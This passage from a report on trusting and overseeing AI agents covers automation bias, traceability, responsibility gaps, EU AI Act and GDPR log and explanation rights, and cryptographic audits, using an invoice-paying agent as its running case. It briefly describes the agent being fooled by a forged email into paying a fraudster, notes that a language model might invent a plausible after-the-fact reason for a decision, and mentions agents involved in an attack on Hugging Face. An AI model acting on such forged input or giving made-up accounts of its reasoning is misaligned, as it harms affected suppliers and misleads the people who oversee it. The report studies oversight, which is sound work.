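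### After a visible mistake, and without feedback

People may start with high hopes for a new system or deep suspicion of it. Papagni, de Pagter and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial agents’ explainability to support trust*, argue that trust is most at risk at the first encounter and after unexpected behaviour. They describe an experiment by Robinette and colleagues in which a robot guided people out of a risky situation. When the robot failed, both people's reported trust in it and their willingness to follow it later fell.

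Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues had reported a similar reaction in 2015. People tended to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, which the researchers called an error. Avoiding algorithms can lead to worse decisions. Ahn and colleagues cite a review of 136 comparisons in health-related prediction, in which algorithms beat clinicians in 64, matched them in 64 and lost in eight. In the dating experiments, people did turn away from the AI after a failure that left them worse off, but over ten couples its successes more than made up for this.

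Whether people are wrong to rely less on an agent after an error depends on the agent's record. Assuming a uniform prior, an agent with nine correct payments and no errors has an expected success rate of 90.9 per cent, and one error lowers it to 83.3 per cent. For an agent with 1,000 correct payments, one error lowers the rate only from 99.9 to 99.8 per cent. A clerk who has just watched a wrong payment go out may feel equally alarmed in both cases. She would react more sensibly if the company showed her the error together with the agent's whole record.

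Zhuoran Lu and Ming Yin found in 2021 that when people get little feedback, they often judge a model by how much it agrees with them in cases where they have an opinion. This can be reasonable, because a more accurate model may agree with them more often. For example, if a clerk makes the right decision on 90 per cent of invoices and an agent's mistakes are unrelated to hers, she will agree with the agent on 86 per cent of invoices when it is right 95 per cent of the time, and on 74 per cent when it is right 80 per cent of the time.

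The method fails when the agent's mistakes are related to the clerk's. An agent that had learned to copy the clerk, mistakes included, would agree with her every time but be right on only 90 per cent of invoices. A perfect agent would agree with her on 90 per cent and would seem worse. If the clerk and the agent both accept forged orders, she will be most confident about the invoices that are losing the company money. So a company that gives clerks no feedback shouldn't treat their satisfaction with an agent as evidence that it works.

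### From forecasts to agents that act

The dating experiments differ from the accounts department in ways that probably matter more than the difference in subject. Participants looked at every couple, made every final forecast themselves, learned the outcome at once, and could lose at most 50 cents on a forecast. The invoice agent pays without approval, and a complaint may take a month to reach the company. A clerk also cannot move halfway towards a payment, as a participant can with a forecast, so relying on an agent that acts means leaving its work unchecked or giving it more to do.

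The finding that visible results affect people more than charts do may well carry over to agents, since results are easier to understand in both settings, but the size of the effect probably won't. Overshooting has no exact equivalent, though a manager who raises an agent's payment limit from 500 euros to 50,000 after seeing ten correct payments has also gone further than the evidence supports.

Research on automation is closer to the case of autonomous agents because it includes people who only watch. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions and ignore contrary information, even when that information is correct. It leads to errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice, as the pilots who shut down a healthy engine did, and errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the system didn't point it out. In a 2005 simulation, experienced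 air-traffic controllers used a device that warned them of possible conflicts between aircraft. When the device failed near the end of the simulation, far fewer of them noticed a conflict than when they had worked without it.

Norman warned that a system's good record can make people even less alert. They stay more alert when a system's reliability varies over time than when it is constant. The forged orders a company plants to train its clerks would also give them something to find, which may help keep them alert without making the agent less reliable.

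Records of real use could in principle show how people supervise agents outside the laboratory. If an agent asks before each risky step, its software can log every approval and every interruption by the user. But approvals are hard to interpret. Suppose two clerks each review 1,000 payments, of which 20 are wrong. One rejects ten wrong payments and the other rejects ten correct ones. Both approve 99 per cent of the payments, but the first catches half the errors and the second catches none.

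A drop in individual approvals is just as ambiguous. A user who lets a coding agent run without asking for approval may have stopped paying attention, or may be watching and interrupting when something goes wrong, which can be the better way to supervise a long run. Telling these apart requires knowing which runs should have been interrupted.

The developer of an agent has the largest collection of such records but usually can't tell whether the work a user approved was any good. The agent's experienced users are also a selected group, because people who were unhappy with it have mostly left, and those who stay may give it different tasks. Anthropic's figures on how long Claude Code works after each instruction likewise don't show whether users were right to let it run that long.

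### Whether the results refute the traceability condition

In the experiments, feedback raised reliance and explanations didn't. These results neither confirm the feedback condition nor undermine the traceability condition, because both conditions are about when people are justified in relying on an agent, and the experiments measured only whether they relied on it. A tidy dashboard could raise reliance more than either feedback or explanations without justifying it. People who overshot an AI's forecast after seeing a few good results relied on it more, often with less justification.

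None of the experiments gave people a trace, meaning a record of what an agent had looked up, compared and done. Participants saw formulas, charts and highlighted words that explained a model. Most were members of the public working for a few dollars. An auditor who uses a trace to investigate a disputed payment is doing a different job. Expertise alone may not prevent excessive trust, though. Ahn and colleagues cite research in which data scientists put too much trust in tools for interpreting models.

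Grodzinsky and colleagues predicted that people will be less likely to trust agents whose decision process is hidden. The apartment experiments count against this, because people followed a hidden model as closely as a visible one. The prediction was about the long run, so a session of about twenty minutes can't refute it, but so far there is little sign of the reluctance they expected.

The experiments also weaken the assumption, sometimes made by defenders of traceability, that people who can see how a system works will rely on it more wisely. People who saw the apartment formula had the information they needed to notice the overpriced bathrooms, but they noticed less than people who didn't see it. Under the causal test from Jacovi and colleagues, reliance is warranted only if it would change when the system got worse. Seeing the formula made people's reliance less responsive to a bad prediction.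 A trace on a server can make justified reliance possible, but clerks need a manageable task, and probably some training, before their reliance becomes better justified.

Jacovi and colleagues proposed an experiment in which researchers make a copy of the agent worse and see whether reliance falls. To test fairly whether traceability is a condition for trust, researchers could extend this experiment by giving traces to only half of the clerks. Suppose that clerks without traces opened 10 per cent of the sound agent's payments and 15 per cent of the faulty one's, while clerks with traces opened 10 and 40 per cent. Both groups would rely on the sound agent equally, so an experiment with that agent alone would find that traces had no effect. But the clerks with traces would reduce their reliance on the faulty agent far more.

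## Who can inspect the record and who answers for the outcome

Even if traces help the clerks, the company's suppliers never see them because they are on the company's server, and few suppliers could interpret them anyway. Suppliers depend on the invoice agent for their income, but they can still have good grounds for relying on it if someone else reads the traces for them, as von Eschenbach's patient relies on a doctor who relies on a technician.

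How far traceability and feedback justify trust in an agent depends on the people who connect them. Someone reading the record has to recognise a problem and report it, and someone has to correct the agent. If each of these three steps succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the others, about 73 per cent of problems lead to a correction (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Delay matters too. If an auditor reads traces every January and the agent starts failing in February, suppliers may lose money for eleven months while trusting a clean audit report.

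### One disputed payment

Suppose a self-employed plumber bills the company 1,800 euros. The next day the agent receives an email that seems to come from her and gives a new bank account. The agent updates her details and pays the money into that account. The email came from a fraudster, and a month later the plumber complains that she has received nothing.

| Person | What they can normally see | What they can judge | What they miss |
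|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk who uses the agent | Invoice, order, a "paid" mark on the screen | Whether the amount matches the order | The change of account |
| The company | Full trace, its own rules, bank statement | Whether the agent kept to the rules | Whether other customers have had the same problem |
| The agent's developer | Software versions, other customers' reports, traces if it hosts the agent | Whether an update caused the change | Whether the plumber sent the email |
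| Auditor | Whatever a contract or the law lets her see | Whether the trace, mail server and bank agree, and how often the agent has changed accounts | Anything outside those terms |
| The plumber | Her own invoice, emails and bank account | That the email is false and no money has arrived | Everything inside the company |

The plumber sees the least of the process but has the best evidence that the outcome was wrong. The company could settle much of the dispute by showing her just the email from the trace, which she would immediately recognise as a forgery. She doesn't need the other fields, some of which contain details about other suppliers or the company's defences against fraud. European guidance that PANELFIT reproduces similarly calls for explanations suited to the recipient, such as a layperson, a regulator or a researcher.

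### Tracing an outcome to a person

Knowing which step went wrong doesn't settle who should answer for it. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". We normally blame a machine's operator for using it wrongly and its manufacturer for making it badly. Both judgements assume that the person could have foreseen and prevented what the machine did. If a machine keeps changing its behaviour by learning, Matthias argued, there may be nobody with enough knowledge and control to deserve the blame.

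Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for avoiding such gaps in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The first is that the system responds to the relevant human reasons. The second, the tracing condition, is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system is in a position to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world, and to understand that others may legitimately hold that person responsible for those effects.

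The person who answers for a harm need not be in control when it happens. A drunk driver may be unable to steer, but we still blame him because he chose to drink before driving. Similarly, a manager who knowingly gave an agent the power to make a payment can be responsible for that payment even if it went out while she was asleep.

This kind of tracing leads to a person, whereas the traceability that Durante and Grodzinsky wanted leads to the steps and data behind a decision. The plumber's case shows how a company can have the second without the first. Suppose the log is complete and contains the following:

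- In March, the developer released an update that let the agent change bank details on the basis of emails. An engineer knew what the feature did, but assumed that customers would confirm each change by phone.
- The company's IT department installed the update automatically, as it did every month.
- The accounts manager was in charge of payments and accepted that she would answer for them, but the notes that came with the update mentioned only "better handling of supplier emails".
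- The finance director had approved the agent's payment limit a year earlier, when it couldn't change accounts.

An investigator can trace the 1,800 euros back through all of these events and still not find anyone who satisfies the tracing condition. The engineer understood the feature but had no reason to think he answered for this company's payments. The manager knew she answered for them but had no way of knowing about the feature.

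This differs slightly from Matthias's gap because the agent didn't learn anything and the engineer could have predicted what it would do. The developer can rightly be blamed for not describing the feature properly, but that doesn't close the gap, because it leaves open who at the company was supposed to decide whether emails could change bank details. If the notes had described the feature plainly, the manager would have satisfied the condition even without reading them, because she would have been in a position to understand the feature.

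The plumber can probably get her money whether or not anyone deserves blame. Paying a stranger doesn't normally settle a debt, so the company still owes her 1,800 euros. Liability of this kind can fill the financial part of a responsibility gap. But the company will make the same mistake again unless someone has the authority to change the arrangement and knows it's their job.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and versions aren't enough for work that people and AI share, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation and oversight that nobody exercises. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* advises that an organisation chart doesn't prove oversight. The evidence should name the reviewer and record what she may decide, what should make her step in and whom she should alert. A company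 could go a little further and keep each new agent capability switched off until a named person has accepted it in writing.

### Logs under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for recruitment, credit checks, education, law enforcement and migration, under Annex III, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). They also include products such as medical devices and lifts, or their safety components, under Annex I. Neither annex lists paying invoices, so the invoice agent is probably exempt. If the company also used it to judge individual customers' creditworthiness, that use would be high-risk.

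For high-risk systems, the Act divides the duties between the provider, who develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it:

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system can record events automatically throughout its life |
| 13 | Provider | Instructions that let the deployer interpret the system's output and collect its logs |
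| 14 | Provider | A design that lets overseers understand the system's limits, and override or stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keeping the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keeping the logs under its control for at least six months, monitoring the system, and giving oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it |

These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, partly because technical standards were late. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if someone significantly changes their design. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank could therefore buy a credit-scoring system in November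 2027 and use it for years without the logs that Article 12 requires.

This makes some sense because traceability matters most when a system changes. But a rejected borrower has the same interest in a record however old the system is.

Article 12 leaves providers considerable freedom over what to log. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, logs must support traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" and help people identify risks and monitor the system. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified it. A provider of credit-scoring software must decide for itself whether to log the text of the application, for example.

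Six months is also a short time for some disputes. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer has to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, so longer storage is allowed and may sometimes be required. But someone who learns after eight months that a bank refused them a loan because of a faulty score may find that the bank has deleted the log.

Under Article 14, providers must design systems so that overseers can stay aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address how the design and setting of the work also cause the bias. The apartment experiments give this some support. Participants did better when a message pointed out what was unusual about a particular apartment, which is more specific than a general reminder to be careful. If a deployer gives a clerk ten seconds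 per case, her oversight will be poor however well she understands the bias.

### What someone can ask about a decision

People affected by automated decisions already have rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where such decisions are allowed because a contract requires them or the person agreed to them, the person can demand human review and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) gives the person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Because the GDPR protects only people, these rights cover a self-employed plumber but not a limited company.

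In case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what that information has to include. An Austrian operator had refused a customer a phone contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit reference agency. The customer's credit score was in fact good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). Antunes (2025) reports that Dun & Bradstreet gave only limited explanations and invoked its trade secrets.

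In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union decided that the organisation responsible for the data must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. According to the summary in the Court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because an algorithm isn't a concise and intelligible explanation. The Court thought it could be appropriate to say how far different data would have led to a different result, which is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017.

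Suppose the agent's fraud score leads it to hold the plumber's next invoice. Telling her that "our system detected a risk" would fall well short. A better answer would be that the system checked the amount and the age of her bank account, and would have paid if either had been normal. The words "actually applied" also seem to require that the explanation match how the decision was made. If a language model made up a plausible reason afterwards, the company would have described a procedure it didn't use.

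The Court also rejected a rule in Austrian law that generally refused access where it would reveal a trade secret. An organisation that wants to withhold such information must now show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. A judge might therefore read the scoring formula while the customer learns only how it used her data. She has to rely on the judge's reading, but unlike the agency, the judge has no commercial reason to hide an error.

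Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company might avoid it by having a clerk click "confirm". An earlier judgment about the German credit agency SCHUFA narrowed this loophole by treating the agency's score itself as the decision if another firm "draws strongly" on it, as Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains.

The AI Act's right to an explanation is broader in this respect, because it also covers decisions people make based on an AI system's output. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the affected person is entitled to have the deployer clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to most Annex III systems, but only where the decision significantly affects the person and other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The consumer organisation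 BEUC campaigned for Article 86, and its *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that consumers can't challenge unfair or mistaken decisions without it.

It is unclear whether anyone can use this right as of December 2026. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that the Omnibus postponed several parts of it, including the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 appears to apply already, because it is in Chapter IX and the amended list of dates doesn't give that chapter a later start. But the postponed sections include the rules that define which systems are high-risk, and the exemption for existing systems covers the whole Act apart from its outright bans. Someone refused a bank loan this winter would do better to start with the GDPR.

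The GDPR may change too. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, agreed a position that would let organisations treat a request for data as excessive if they can show "an abusive intention". This is still a proposal, because talks with the European Parliament can't begin until Parliament has its own position.

### Recorders in cars

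Road traffic law has gone further than AI law in giving people access to the records they need. Since 2017, German law has required cars with highly automated driving functions to store the time and position whenever control passes between the driver and the system, the system prompts the driver to take over, or the system has a technical fault. After an accident, the car's owner must make these data available to others who need them for a legal claim. The data are normally deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. UN Regulation 157, an international rule for automated lane-keeping, requires similar records.

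The record lets an injured pedestrian find out whether the driver or the system was in control, without depending on the driver's memory or the manufacturer's goodwill. It is useful because the law has already defined the roles, so attention turns to the manufacturer if the system was in control and to the driver if not.

But investigators need other data to learn why the system failed to brake. The record also may not settle who is responsible at a handover. Suppose the system asked the driver to take over three seconds before a crash, and she had her hands on the wheel two seconds later. The record would correctly show that she was in control, but she had only one second to prevent a crash that the system had let develop. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they hardly controlled. A clerk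 who approves 300 of the agent's payments an hour could end up in the same position.

### Checking without seeing everything

A company may have good reasons to keep its payment rules secret. If suppliers knew that its agent ignores discrepancies of up to one per cent, some would add 0.9 per cent to every bill. *Accountable Algorithms* (Joshua Kroll and colleagues, 2017) describes how an organisation can keep a rule secret and still prove that it applied the rule it had chosen in advance.

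The first tool is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. On 1 January the company takes its rule R and a long random number r, and publishes the hash

C = H(R, r)

If a dispute arises in June, the company gives the rule R and the random number r to a judge or auditor, who recomputes the hash and compares it with C. The company can't substitute a more convenient rule, because the hash wouldn't match. The random number keeps the rule secret until then. Without it, a supplier who knew the form of the rule could compute the hash for each of the 50 possible limits from 0.1 to 5.0 per cent, in steps of 0.1, and see which one matched C.

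With a commitment alone, somebody eventually has to see the rule. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a standard illustration, you have a red ball and a green ball, and a friend who can't tell the two colours apart. To prove that the balls differ, you hand them to him. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and you say whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, and you would guess right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers he can be confident that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

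For the invoice agent, the company would also commit to the data it used, x, with a second random number s. It publishes D = H(x, s) and then proves this statement:

There are R, r, x and s such that C = H(R, r), D = H(x, s) and R(x) = "hold".

The supplier learns that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, leads to a hold. If every supplier checks a proof against the same published C, they also know that the company used the same rule for all of them. Kroll and colleagues call this property procedural regularity. It would be useful in a visa lottery, for example, where applicants have no other way to check that officials drew the winners as promised.

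Proof that a company followed a rule doesn't show that the rule is good. A company that committed to "hold every invoice from a supplier with a foreign name" could prove that it had applied this rule perfectly. If people can state exactly what makes a rule acceptable, the company can sometimes prove that its rule meets that requirement. For instance, it might prove that the rule never uses the supplier's name, but it couldn't prove that the rule "treats suppliers fairly" because that requirement is too vague.

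The proof also does not show that the data are true. The agent that paid the fraudster could have followed its rule exactly, because the false account was in its data. The company can open the second commitment to the supplier alone by giving her x and s. She can then see whether the agent read her invoice correctly, which she is often the best person to judge.

Proofs of this kind are practical for a short set of rules. For a large language model, they take far more computation than running the model, so they suit the arrangement in which a language model only extracts the fields and the decision follows written rules.

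### Outside auditors in 2026

The law doesn't require an outside auditor for most high-risk systems. The provider of a credit-scoring system, for example, checks the system's compliance itself before selling it. Among Annex III systems, only some biometric ones need assessment by an outside body. The Omnibus added a list of technologies that these bodies can apply to assess. The list puts agentic AI in a residual category for "emerging" technologies, which suggests there is little settled practice for assessing it.

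Public authorities have stronger powers. Since July 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had sole responsibility for systems built on a general-purpose model if the same company or group developed both. It can demand information and order inspections, and a firm that refuses faces daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily income or turnover. The office must publish its decisions against firms, including their names and the main content, while respecting confidential information. A supplier could therefore read the office's conclusions about an agent without seeing the traces behind them.

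Under the amended Act, national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, request documents from the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI products. That authority must obtain them from the provider or deployer if necessary. This works only where such a regulator exists, and the Future of Privacy Forum reports that several member states have yet to appoint one.

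Other auditors have access because the company invites them. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research read the agents' reasoning after the attack on Hugging Face, which gave them deeper access than most legal duties to keep documents would. But an invited auditor can't insist on seeing more. A company that hires someone to audit its invoice agent could reduce this problem by giving her a contractual right to choose which payments to check, compare them with the bank's records, and publish her findings without the company's approval.
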